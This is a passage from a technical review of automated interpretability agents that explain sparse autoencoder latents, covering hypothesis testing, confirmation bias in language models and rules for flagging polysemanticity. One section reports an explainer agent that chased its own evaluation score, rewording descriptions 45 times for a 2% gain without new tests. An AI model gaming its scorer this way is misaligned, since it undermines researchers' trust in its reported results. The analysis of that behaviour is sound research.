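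| Test text | Result | Probability under $\theta_1$ (both) | Probability under $\theta_2$ (Socrates only) | Contribution to $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plato | inactive | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Socrates, six texts | active each time | 0.95 each | 0.95 each | 1 |
| Los Angeles | active | 0.90 | 0.02 | 45 |

Each of the six successes was equally likely under both claims, so their combined ratio is $(0.95/0.95)^6 = 1$, and they don't help distinguish the claims. The rejected hypothesis doesn't help either. Its rejection shows that "Greek philosophers" was too broad, but not whether the unit has a second meaning.

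If a reader had given the second meaning a 10% chance beforehand, or odds of 1 to 9, the factor of 45 from one Los Angeles text would raise the odds to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. If the unit had stayed inactive, the factor would have been $0.10/0.98$, or about 0.1, which is substantial evidence against the second meaning.

The factor is 45 whatever the explainer concludes about that text, even if it accepts "Socrates" and dismisses the Los Angeles activation as noise. Real descriptions contain hints of this kind. In one that Han and colleagues print, SAGE describes a latent in Qwen3-4B as a detector of the ending of "can't", with "occasional spillover". The spillover could be noise or a sign that the latent also detects something else, and a reader would need the activations to judge.

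The starting texts belong in the calculation because they are the texts that activated the unit most strongly. Suppose all ten are about Socrates. If Los Angeles accounted for half of the unit's strongest texts, the probability of drawing ten Socrates texts would be $0.5^{10}$, about one in a thousand, so the sample would be strong evidence against a second meaning. If Los Angeles accounted for only 5%, the probability would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.6, and the sample would be very weak evidence. And if the unit responded to Los Angeles reliably but more weakly, Los Angeles texts might never reach the top ten. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the strongest activations of Gemma-2-2B latents often looked clean, while the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, looked different and much noisier.

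The likelihood ratio also stays valid whenever the explainer decides to stop. If the unit responded only to Socrates, the chance of the ratio ever reaching 45 would be at most 1 in 45, however many tests the explainer ran. Ordinary p-values don't have this guarantee. InterpAgent, for example, calculates a new p-value for each hypothesis. If five hypotheses were all worthless and their tests independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* proposes sequential tests for SAE latents that let a researcher stop at any point without raising the false-alarm rate. Khera applies them to the effects of switching a latent off, but an explainer's text tests could use the same kind of statistic.

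### When the explainer's choices do carry information

The cancellation fails if the explainer saw something about the unit that the log omits. For example, if a log leaves out the ten starting texts, the first hypothesis is informative, because an explainer that opens with "Socrates" has presumably just read about Socrates. InterpAgent can start from a label that someone else wrote, probably after seeing activations that InterpAgent's log does not contain. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could look at weakly activating texts and at the words a latent promotes. If its log listed only its tests, a sudden switch to Los Angeles might mean that it had found a Los Angeles text elsewhere.

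Logs that record the verdicts but not the activations create a related problem. A reader can still learn a little from the verdicts, since GPT-5 based them on the activations. The number of rejections is some evidence about the unit, but it is a poor substitute for the missing measurements, and interpreting it requires knowing how readily the explainer gives that verdict.

The other exception is prior knowledge of the unit, such as a published description of the latent that the language model may have memorised. Suppose the model would write a Los Angeles test with probability 0.3 if it had read that the unit responds to Los Angeles, and with probability 0.001 otherwise. If it could have read this only because it was true, the choice of text alone would favour that description by a factor of 300, several times as strong as the evidence from the activation. But a reader can use that factor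 only if they know what the model had read.

An explainer's general knowledge, of Greek philosophy for example, does no harm here because it is the same whichever claim is true. The same goes for most of what DAFI learns from one latent to the next. According to *From Input to Output*, DAFI's stored lessons affect its later hypotheses, its choice of tools and contexts, and which steps it repeats. These lessons can make the search on the two-hundredth latent look very different from the search on the first, but they cancel from the ratio because the agent learned them before it saw the latent. A lesson from a closely related latent, such as another fragment of the same split feature, would be an exception.

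### Positive and negative tests

The explainer's choices cancel, but they still determine which activations enter the product. An explainer that tests only Socrates texts will never obtain the factor of 45.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, worked out when each kind of test can expose a mistake. They were responding to psychologists who had criticised people for mostly testing cases that fit their own hypothesis. They argued that the value of such positive tests depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. The following table sets this out for units.

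| Hypothesis compared with the truth | Example | Can a positive test expose the error? | Can a negative test expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| too narrow | "Socrates", for a unit that also fires on Los Angeles | no | yes |
| too broad | "contractions with *n't*", for a latent that fires only on "can't" | yes | no |
| partly overlapping | "Greek philosophers", for the Socrates and Los Angeles unit | yes | yes |
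| entirely separate | "Roman emperors", for the same unit | yes | yes |
| correct | "Socrates or Los Angeles", for the same unit | no error to expose | no error to expose |

Neuronpedia's description of the "can't" latent covered English contractions with "n't" in general, so SAGE wrote texts containing "won't" and "don't". Both were positive tests of that description, but neither activated the latent.

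When an explainer misses a unit's second meaning, its hypothesis is too narrow. Every text about Socrates activates the unit, so the "Socrates" hypothesis will keep passing if the explainer tests it only on such texts. Only texts that aren't about Socrates can reveal the second meaning.

Klayman and Ha nevertheless defended positive tests as a sensible default. Let $z_+$ be the chance that a text which fits the hypothesis fails to activate the unit, and $z_-$ the chance that a text which doesn't fit activates it anyway. Suppose also that the hypothesis covers the right proportion $p$ of all texts, even if it covers some of the wrong ones. Each text that it wrongly includes must then be matched by one that it wrongly leaves out, so $p\,z_+ = (1-p)\,z_-$, and

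$$\frac{z_+}{z_-} = \frac{1-p}{p} .$$

If a latent fires on one text in a thousand and the explainer's hypothesis covers the same number of texts, a randomly chosen positive test is 999 times as likely to expose an error as a randomly chosen negative one. Most latents fire rarely, so an explainer should favour positive tests when its hypothesis is about the right size.

The argument fails when the hypothesis covers only one of two meanings, because $z_+$ is then zero. Only negative tests can reveal the missing meaning, but random ones rarely will. If one text in 20,000 is about Los Angeles, an explainer would need about 14,000 random texts for an even chance of including one.

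Current systems choose better negative tests than that, but for a different purpose. InterpAgent's closely matched negative controls for "Socrates" would probably be about Plato or Athens. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) also look for negative sentences close to the activating ones, and find that these are more effective at falsifying explanations, which tend to be too broad. Close negatives help find where the first meaning ends, but they can easily miss an unrelated second meaning, which could be anywhere.

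Klayman and Ha also discuss a more promising approach: starting from cases known to have the property and checking whether they fit the hypothesis. For a unit, this means collecting texts that activate it and looking for any that the description doesn't cover. If half of the activating texts are about Los Angeles and the description omits it, each text drawn has an even chance of exposing the gap. Searching the unit's own activations is a far better way to find a second meaning than inventing negative tests, as long as the sample includes more than the strongest activations. SAGE takes a small step in this direction by instructing GPT-5, in its review prompt, to check whether any strongly activating tokens in the starting texts remain untested.

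Its main loop has the opposite tendency, to narrow descriptions, because it relies mostly on positive tests, which can show that a description is too broad but not that it is too narrow. SAGE's descriptions were narrower than Neuronpedia's in its published comparisons, which include the "can't" latent and one that Neuronpedia had linked to Java exceptions in general but SAGE tied to the string "IllegalArgument". The narrower descriptions may well be right, but the testing procedure would produce this pattern anyway, so the pattern is not evidence that these latents have no further triggers.

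### How often language models test outside their hypothesis

No one appears to have measured this habit directly in SAE explainers, but two studies from 2026 measured it in games where a language model must discover a hidden rule. Both build on a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Many people guessed something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and proposed more triples that fitted their guess. Only six got the rule right on their first announcement. Those six had made 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for each test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for everyone else.

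In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a version of this task to eleven language-model configurations. Three Qwen3 models were each tested with their step-by-step "thinking" mode on and off. Each of the 80 test games began with a triple that satisfied four rules, one of which was the hidden target. On each of up to 45 turns, the language model stated its current guess at the rule, proposed a new triple and was told whether the triple followed the hidden rule. Jhaveri and colleagues translated each guess into code to check automatically whether the proposed triple fitted the guess.

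Every configuration used fewer tests that contradicted its guess than tests that fitted it, with ratios from 0.14 to 0.72. At 0.14, only about one test in eight could have shown that the guess was too narrow. Within both the thinking and non-thinking groups, configurations with higher ratios tended to solve more games.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts adapted from research on people. Think-in-Opposites tells the language model to pick a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. Dual-Goal asks it to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all others, called MED. The averages below, calculated from their results for each configuration, differ sharply between the two groups.

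| | Original prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games solved, six thinking configurations | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Games solved, five non-thinking configurations | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Contradicting tests per fitting test, thinking | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Contradicting tests per fitting test, non-thinking | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The study's main result, an improvement from 42% to 56%, therefore applies only to the thinking configurations. In the non-thinking configurations, the change in testing habits was not statistically significant, and Dual-Goal slightly reduced success. These configurations also tested outside their guesses more often to begin with, yet solved less than half as many games as the thinking ones, so running negative tests evidently isn't enough if the guesses are poor.

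Training also reduced the bias. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to imitate the tests that the larger Qwen3-32B chose under Think-in-Opposites. This almost tripled its success rate and more than doubled its ratio of contradicting to fitting tests, without a special prompt at test time. They also trained Qwen3-8B on its own Think-in-Opposites tests, after which it solved 60% of problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition within six attempts, up from 33%. The habit therefore seems to carry over to other tasks.

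*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses word categories instead of numbers, which brings the task closer to describing a latent. Its games are designed to encourage a first guess that is too narrow. A player might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, when the hidden category is "animal". The player then has 20 turns to propose other sets of three items and guess the category. Twelve language models played 100 games each, and a second copy of the same model judged whether the items belonged to the category.

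GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most games, 75%, and only 27% of its tests were positive. Among models without extended reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and the best of these models, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41% of its games. Across the twelve models, those that ran more positive tests tended to solve fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). Stronger models might both choose better tests and solve more games, so Bertolazzi and colleagues also fitted a regression across all 1,200 games that allowed for differences between models. Going from no positive tests to only positive tests multiplied the odds of solving a game by 0.016, while errors by the judging copy had no clear effect.

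They tested no prompt or training to reduce the bias. Reasoning models generally made fewer positive tests than the others, but one of them, the small GPT-5-Nano, solved only 12% of its games. Neither study covers the newest language models, which may well be less biased.

An explainer of SAE latents has a somewhat different task. Its first description is often too broad, and then positive tests are the right ones. The low success rates in these games are therefore weak evidence of how well an explainer will narrow "contractions with *n't*" down to "can't". They are much more relevant to the Socrates unit, where the first description is correct but incomplete and the explainer has to test inputs that the description doesn't cover.

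FALSIFYBENCH also provides fairly direct evidence against treating a long list of failed hypotheses as a sign of complexity. All of its hidden rules were single, everyday categories such as "animal" or "food", yet players tried many wrong hypotheses, some of which had little to do with the answer. In failed games, players tended to make more guesses that only partly overlapped with the hidden category. They also guessed rules about spelling, such as that every item began with the letter "a". At least one spelling guess appeared in 92% of GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games. A similar search on a latent would produce a log of unrelated, rejected hypotheses even if the latent had one simple meaning.

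The explainer's instructions also shape its search path. InterpAgent's instructions call for diverse revisions, so some of the variety in its logs would be there whatever the unit was like. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) went further and instructed a language model to look for counterexamples. They studied latents that seemed to respond to reasoning, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Inserting a few of the tokens most associated with a latent into ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of the candidates. For the remaining latents that they analysed, the language model wrote both non-reasoning texts that activated the latent, such as a casual complaint about a noisy coffee machine, and reworded pieces of reasoning that did not activate it.

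No latent passed as a genuine detector of reasoning. That conclusion rests on the texts and their activations, and it would be just as strong if someone had found the same texts by accident. But the number of counterexamples depends heavily on how hard the researchers told the language model to look. A SAGE search on the same latents might have found far fewer.

### An agent that pursued its own score

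Parkhamchuk and Payne's study, done in the mentored AI safety research programme SPAR, shows how an explainer's incentives can dominate its search. Before the study, they checked 50 of Delphi's one-shot descriptions by hand and judged 19 inadequate. Seven did not match the range of texts that activated the latent, and another seven described the input to a latent whose main role was to affect the model's output. Three were unclear or too long, and two were wrong.

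They built their agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, to fix these problems. Besides ordinary positive and negative tests, it could write matched pairs that differed in one respect and difficult cases meant to disprove its hypothesis. In principle, this is a better set of tests than SAGE's. But the agent could also score its own description at any time, and it increasingly worked to raise that score.

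The clearest example is the search that ended in 45 rewordings for a 2% gain. The agent did no new investigation while rewording, so the 45 extra hypotheses add no evidence about the latent. Its opening guess that the latent was polysemantic isn't evidence either, because it came before the tests.

The agent made little use of its other tools. It seldom amplified latents, because knowing a latent's effect on the output did not improve its detection or fuzzing score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted the agent's prompt, its descriptions also grew more like Delphi's, which the scoring favoured. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent without testing any hypotheses.

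The agent tended to abandon correct descriptions in long runs, which took between 60,000 and 350,000 tokens. Letting it save notes and reread them before writing its final description helped. The log of such a run is worth keeping for anyone studying the latent, because it still contains the activations that supported the correct description, even though the final description doesn't account for them.

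In the final comparison on 27 latents, the human experts' average was low mostly because of their detection and fuzzing scores. On the embedding-based score, the experts, the agent and Delphi were all within two points. Parkhamchuk and Payne also grouped the latents by the share of total activation that came from each latent's most common token. A latent is "narrow" if it fires almost entirely on one word and "diffuse" if its activation is spread over many. The scores below are averages in percent, and the last column takes the best of the three descriptions for each latent.

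| Group | Share of activation from the most common token | Latents | Human experts | Agent | Delphi | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 50% or more | 5 | 70.0 | 91.6 | 89.5 | 91.6 |
| Moderate | 20–50% | 12 | 70.2 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| Broad | 10–20% | 5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 79.0 |
| Diffuse | under 10% | 5 | 59.5 | 74.2 | 76.2 | 76.7 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne interpret this as a ceiling that all three methods approach on difficult latents. That fits the agent and Delphi, which score within two points of each other on diffuse latents, but not the human experts, who score about 15 points lower. All three do score lower on diffuse latents than on narrow ones. The agent's and Delphi's scores also have a correlation of 0.81 across the 27 latents, even though the agent ran experiments and Delphi only read examples.

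The share of a latent's activation that falls on one token predicts how well very different procedures will do. Because this share is computed directly from the activations, without an explainer, the result is evidence about the latent itself in a way that the 45 rewordings are not. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that splitting, absorption and polysemanticity may leave some latents without a clean one-sentence description, but they call their evidence for this weak.

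There are only five diffuse latents, and Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the automated descriptions and scored all of them, so the scorer could account for part of the ceiling. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, EleutherAI raises this concern about explanation-based scores in general, because they mix the quality of the explaining and scoring procedure with the interpretability of the latent. In the SPAR study, the description "Month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing, while "function words in narrative text" scored 39% and 68%. The second latent might have several meanings, or it might equally have a single grammatical one that is hard for a language model to apply. The score would be low in either case.

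## Rival explanations that survive as a sign of polysemanticity

When a search ends with two descriptions that both seem to fit the unit, SAGE and InterpAgent each have a rule for concluding that the unit is polysemantic. The inference has some support, since a unit activated by texts about Socrates and texts about Los Angeles doesn't respond to Socrates alone. But the two descriptions can also describe examples of one broader concept, or settings in which the same word appears, and neither rule tests for this.

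### SAGE: accepted hypotheses that do not overlap

SAGE treats a latent as polysemantic when GPT-5 accepts several hypotheses that don't overlap. How easily this happens depends on the four starting hypotheses. Under the prompt that Han and colleagues publish, these are a specific claim about the latent, an alternative to that claim, a guess at what might not activate the latent, and a hypothesis that covers "different aspects". Some of the variety among the accepted hypotheses therefore comes from the instructions.

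If the guess about what won't activate the latent is right, GPT-5 can accept it alongside a correct claim about what does. The two claims don't overlap, so under a literal reading of SAGE's rule, a latent with one meaning would count as having two.

Han and colleagues print eleven of SAGE's descriptions, and five of them come in two parts.

| Latent | First part | Second part | What the second part adds |
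|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 11 | locking constructs in code | everyday uses of "lock" leave it inactive | a limit on the first part |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | phrasing typical of encyclopedic definitions | certain lists and "is" phrases leave it inactive | a limit on the first part |
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 3 | the word "terrestrial" | weak activation on "aquatic" in a list with "terrestrial" | spillover from the first part |
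| Gemma-2-2B, layer 11 | "sudden" and "suddenly" | activation on the comma and "was" after "Suddenly" | spillover from the first part |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 3 | the word "amnesty" | "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" | possibly a second meaning |

Only the Qwen3-4B latent has a description whose second part gives a separate trigger. But all four words have an "m" shortly before "st", so the latent might respond to a single spelling pattern. SAGE's description is evidence against this reading because it excludes "hamster" and "Amsterdam", which also fit the pattern.

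The number of meanings also depends on how GPT-5 groups the evidence when it writes the final description. For the locking latent, one hypothesis about Python locks and another about Java's `synchronized` would not overlap, and both would pass. The final description presents them as one kind of construct. That grouping is sensible, but no test required it.

### InterpAgent: distinct hypotheses that pass two thresholds

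InterpAgent's rule is more formal. A hypothesis counts as well supported if its average rank passes one threshold and its judge-coherence rating passes another. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando do not report either threshold's value. A judge model also rates how different the supported hypotheses are in meaning. InterpAgent flags the latent as polysemantic if at least two distinct hypotheses pass both thresholds and neither matches or beats the other on all seven metrics.

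The last condition rules out very little. If the seven comparisons between two hypotheses were independent coin flips without ties, the chance that one hypothesis won all seven would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 = \tfrac{1}{64},$$

or under 2%. The real metrics are correlated, which makes dominance more common, but a single noisy rating is still enough to prevent it.

The French latent from the earlier example, number 9004 in layer 0, shows this. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando present it as their monosemantic case because all four revisions converged on informal French.

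| Description of latent 9004 | Surprisal AUROC | Judge coherence | p-value | Cohen's $d$ | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 2: informal French, technology and online talk | 0.71 | 0.40 | < 0.001 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| Revision 1: informal French, technology | 0.75 | 0.60 | < 0.001 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Revision 4: informal French, technology | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.026 | 1.39 | 3.21 |
| Revision 3: informal French, technology | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.879 | −0.72 | 3.50 |
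| One-shot: knowledge and understanding, technology | 0.77 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.07 |

The one-shot description had an effect size of zero on the measured activations, and the judge gave it the lowest possible rating. But no revision dominates it, because it has the highest surprisal score, which is also a language model's rating. It also differs clearly in meaning from the French descriptions. So only the two unpublished thresholds can have kept InterpAgent from flagging this latent.

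### A latent that did not converge

By contrast, InterpAgent flagged latent 12773 in layer 4 because descriptions of code and equations remained competitive with descriptions of technical and scientific writing.

| Description of latent 12773 | Surprisal AUROC | Judge coherence | p-value | Cohen's $d$ | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureFinder: coding snippets and equations | 0.79 | 0.60 | < 0.001 | 13.07 | 2.286 |
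| One-shot: medical research and methodologies | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.064 | 0.99 | 2.571 |
| Revision 1: pharmacology and geometry terms, often hyphenated | 0.53 | 0.70 | < 0.001 | 8.54 | 3.357 |
| Revision 2: the same, with some Spanish word forms | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.038 | 1.22 | 3.714 |
| Revision 4: scientific discourse with such terms | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.182 | 0.55 | 3.786 |
| Revision 3: the same, with a focus on noun–adjective agreement | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.088 | 0.86 | 5.286 |

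Of the two leading descriptions, the code one came from FeatureFinder and the medical one was the one-shot label. All four revisions ranked below both. The descriptions of this latent therefore failed to converge because the two starting points disagreed and no revision improved on either.

Average ranks cannot show whether the two leaders are both good or both poor. With $K$ descriptions, the average ranks always add up to the same total,

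$$\sum_{h} \bar r(h) = \frac{K(K+1)}{2},$$

so six descriptions have a mean rank of 3.5 whether they are all excellent or all useless. The number of candidates matters too. If the rank threshold were 3, for example, five equally bad descriptions would all pass it, because each would have an average rank of exactly 3. Six equally bad ones would all fail. Only the coherence threshold sets an absolute standard, and it can't be very strict, because the winning description of the French latent scored just 0.40.

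The ranks also exaggerate the difference between the two leaders. When only the code and medical descriptions are ranked, each averages 1.5. They tie on detection, fuzzing and embedding similarity, while the medical description wins on surprisal and judge coherence and the code description wins on the p-value and Cohen's $d$. The p-value nearly duplicates Cohen's $d$, and if it is left out, the medical description takes first place even in the full ranking of six, with an average rank of 2.33 against 2.42.

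The measured activations are more informative. Texts written to fit the code description activated the latent far more than their controls did, but the evidence for the medical description is inconclusive. The published p-values and effect sizes are consistent with about six texts on each side. At that sample size, the 95% confidence interval for an effect of 0.99 runs from roughly −0.2 to 2.2. The latent may respond to medical research, or only to some of the medical texts, perhaps those with statistics. A dozen more medical texts without numbers or symbols would have helped more than the four revisions.

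Marin-Llobet and Ferrando write that when the one-shot description remains the highest ranked, the latent is typically "poorly defined or polysemantic". A ranking of descriptions against one another looks much the same for a poorly defined latent, which has no good description, as for a polysemantic one, which has at least two.

### Counting meanings before the search begins

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary neurons in three language models and counts each neuron's meanings without first testing which hypotheses survive. GPT-4o writes broad explanations of the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, then splits them into single conditions of the form "This neuron activates when ...". An embedding model turns each condition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the HDBSCAN clustering algorithm groups similar conditions. Each group counts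 as one meaning. GPT-4o then refines one description per group for up to five rounds, using a score for how well the description predicts activations.

The table gives the average number of meanings per neuron at the four layers Liu and colleagues examined in each model, from earliest to latest. The last column gives the average prediction score before and after refinement.

| Target model | Earliest | Second | Third | Latest | Score |
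|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.05 | 5.53 | 4.70 | 4.48 | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.48 | 2.49 | 2.22 | 2.32 | 0.53 → 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.26 | 2.42 | 0.47 → 0.57 |

NeuronScope fixes the groups before refinement starts, so refinement can improve the descriptions but cannot change the number of groups. Although NeuronScope is an iterative explainer, its iterations therefore don't affect whether it classifies a neuron as polysemantic.

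The gap between Llama and the other two models is large, and since Liu and colleagues applied the same procedure to all three, it probably reflects some difference in the activating texts. That difference need not be in the number of meanings. Llama's neurons also had the lowest prediction scores, and GPT-4o may write longer, vaguer explanations of neurons that are hard to describe, and those explanations then split into more pieces. By default, HDBSCAN never returns just one cluster, and Liu and colleagues mention no change to that setting, so an average of 2.3 could be close to the lowest that the method can produce. They also chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, and these neurons may not be typical.

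In one published example, neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama ends up with six meanings, all about programming. Three overlap heavily: the symbol "#" or empty brackets in code, "#" at the start of a Python comment, and the start of a comment line. One of GPT-4o's original explanations, that the neuron responds to words such as "calculate" and "compute", disappears at the clustering stage. The count for a single neuron can therefore be inflated by overlapping meanings and also miss meanings lost in clustering.

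Another Llama neuron, number 12085 in the same layer, has three refined descriptions, each broader than the last: the word "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution, and any town in the world. A one-shot description that Liu and colleagues print for comparison lists Corvallis, Auburn, Rolla, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono, among others. These are all American university towns, so the neuron may well have one meaning, which the one-shot description comes closer to than the three refined ones.

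*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works from a unit's activating texts, without searching. PRISM takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the unit's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. Since every unit gets five descriptions, their number is uninformative, so PRISM measures how similar they are to one another. Low average similarity indicates polysemanticity. For one latent, all five descriptions were about time and differed only in context, so PRISM rated it monosemantic.

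This approach avoids the influence of an explainer's search habits, and it uses the unit's own activating texts, which are the best place to look for a second meaning. Kopf and colleagues also compared PRISM's scores with seven people's ratings of eight units, and the two mostly agreed. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, the human score was 0.40 and PRISM's was 0.38.

But five descriptions can resemble one another because they all miss the trigger in the same way. Kopf and colleagues had a language model write texts to fit each description and measured how often those texts activated the unit more than random texts did. On SAE latents from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for the Gemma models, the average was 0.43, where 0.5 is chance. PRISM also rated these units as the most monosemantic.

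In their 2025 work on revising and falsifying explanations, Ma and colleagues use a description format that allows for several meanings. Their explainer builds a description from separate components and refines it through a branching tree of revisions. They report that both the components and the tree improve the explanations. However, separate components may describe a single concept, as "Python locks" and "Java locks" could.

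The two studies of clustered descriptions show no common pattern in how polysemanticity changes with depth. Liu and colleagues write that neurons become increasingly polysemantic in deeper layers, but their counts fall with depth in Llama and barely change in the other two models. Kopf and colleagues found no consistent trend across layers.

### One meaning that looks like two

Some latents do have several unrelated meanings, and training can produce them in a known way. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents for the features in its data merges parts of features that tend to occur together. They think that both conditions, too few latents and correlated features, almost certainly hold for SAEs trained on language models. A flag for polysemanticity is therefore plausible in itself, but several other kinds of unit would leave the same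 two surviving explanations.

Rival explanations can survive because the explainer has not yet named the abstract concept they share. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* describes a latent that looked opaque at first. After repeated testing, the agents concluded that it fires on tokens expressing conceptual parallelism. If a search on this latent had stopped early, its best hypotheses might have been "matching clauses in political speeches" and "paired terms in philosophy". Both would pass positive tests, and a judge would rate them as distinct, so the latent would look polysemantic until someone thought of the shared concept. On latents that are hard to interpret, the agents' explanations predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than existing methods, so at least some apparent complexity disappears with more searching.

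When a word occurs in two settings, an explainer can mistake a latent that responds to the word for one that represents a concept. In a 2026 study, for example, Ma and colleagues activated supposed reasoning latents by inserting a few words into ordinary text. They started with the 100 latents in each configuration that best separated reasoning from other text, and called a latent "token-driven" if the insertion raised its activation by at least 0.8 standard deviations with $p < 0.01$.

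A latent that fires on "wait" could easily produce two surviving hypotheses, such as "self-correction in mathematical solutions" and "hesitation in casual conversation". Inserting "wait" into a recipe would reveal the shared trigger, as would rewording both kinds of text to remove the word. Ma and colleagues did something close to this rewording for the latents that passed the insertion test. Candidate words should be inserted one at a time, because inserting three together, as Ma and colleagues often did, can show that words are enough to activate a latent but not that a single word explains both settings.

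They also give a mathematical reason to expect such latents. Suppose that a piece of reasoning produces the activation vector

$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a fixed cue such as "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. Each of those directions then has a typical strength of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. The sparsity penalty sets any direction weaker than $\lambda/2$ to zero. As the variation spreads over more directions, nearly all of them fall below this cutoff, while a strong enough cue stays above it. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected share of the varying part that survives is at most

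$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

With $\lambda/b = 0.5$, this limit falls from 48% for 16 directions to 5% for 64 and 0.3% for 144. The calculation assumes an ideal dictionary and ignores how SAEs are trained, so it explains why word-driven latents could arise but not how common they are. The ICML version of the study, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes from the experiments that shallow cues can explain most of the candidates.

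Two hypotheses could survive because one describes a latent's input and the other describes its output. For example, DAFI studied a latent that responds to "progress" and promotes "whilst". This can happen with InterpAgent because its opening hypothesis may draw on both the activating texts and the promoted words listed on Neuronpedia. Tests on input texts should eliminate the hypothesis about the output, but it might survive because of the language-model ratings.

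There is slight evidence that output matters for descriptions of SAE latents more generally. On the Gemma Scope latents, Kopf and colleagues found that a rival method that also uses outputs scored 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the best of PRISM's five descriptions, though the confidence intervals overlap widely.

An apparent second meaning may just be noise in a unit's weak activations. The SPAR study found that strong activations often look clean while weaker ones don't. If a unit fires strongly on one topic and faintly on many others, an explainer that looks for a second meaning will probably find one. SAGE's descriptions contain several candidates, such as the faint activation on "aquatic". To count as a second meaning, a response should at least recur across new texts on the topic and stay clearly above the unit's activation on random text. A faint response that passes this check could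 be a real second meaning, because a unit may not respond equally strongly to both.

### Telling "A or B" from a broader C

Suppose two hypotheses, A and B, have survived. The unit might respond to A and B separately, or to a broader concept C that includes both. It might also respond only to A, if the texts about B happened to contain A, or to a word that appeared in both the texts about A and the texts about B. Each possibility would produce a different pattern of activations.

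| Test text | Responds to A or B | Responds to broader C | Responds only to A | Responds to a shared word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without B or the word | active | active | active | inactive |
| B, without A or the word | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| C, but neither A nor B, without the word | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |
| the word, in an unrelated text | inactive | inactive | inactive | active |

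Texts about A alone and B alone are essential, but they can't separate "A or B" from a single concept C that covers both, because both explanations predict activity on those texts. Only a text that fits C but neither A nor B can distinguish them, and SAGE and InterpAgent don't require such a text. SAGE's review prompt instructs GPT-5 to look for gaps and contradictions in the evidence, but not for a single concept that would cover two accepted hypotheses.

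The LessWrong post *exploring decomposability of sae features* is a precedent for such a test. It sampled latents from layer 20 of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and had ChatGPT divide each latent's concept into five sub-components. The aim was to generate texts on related topics and see which activated the latent.

The results of such a test are lopsided. Let $q$ be the probability that the explainer has picked the right C, assuming that some broader concept exists. As in the Socrates example, suppose that a text activates the unit with probability 0.90 if the unit responds to its topic and 0.02 if it doesn't. Then one active text from C favours the broader concept over "A or B" by a factor of

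$$\frac{0.90\,q + 0.02\,(1-q)}{0.02},$$

which is about 14 when $q$ is 0.3. If $n$ such texts all leave the unit inactive, they favour "A or B" by a factor of

$$\frac{0.98^n}{(1-q)\,0.98^n + q\,0.10^n} < \frac{1}{1-q}.$$

If $q$ is 0.3, this factor cannot exceed 1.43, however many texts the explainer tries, because it may have been testing the wrong C. To reach a factor of 10, the explainer would have to be more than 90% sure that it had thought of the right C. Polysemanticity is partly a claim that no unifying concept exists, and an explainer can support that claim only as far as we can trust it to recognise such a concept. Trying several candidates for C is much more useful than testing one repeatedly.

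For latent 12773, A would be code and equations, and B would be prose about medical research without numbers or symbols. C could be technical vocabulary in general, which text from a legal statute or a sailing manual would test. The first revision, which contained hyphenated pharmacology and geometry terms, also produced a very large effect, so the shared trigger might be hyphens or notation. A casual message full of hyphens would check that. These tests are easy, and together they could overturn the polysemanticity flag or make it much more convincing.

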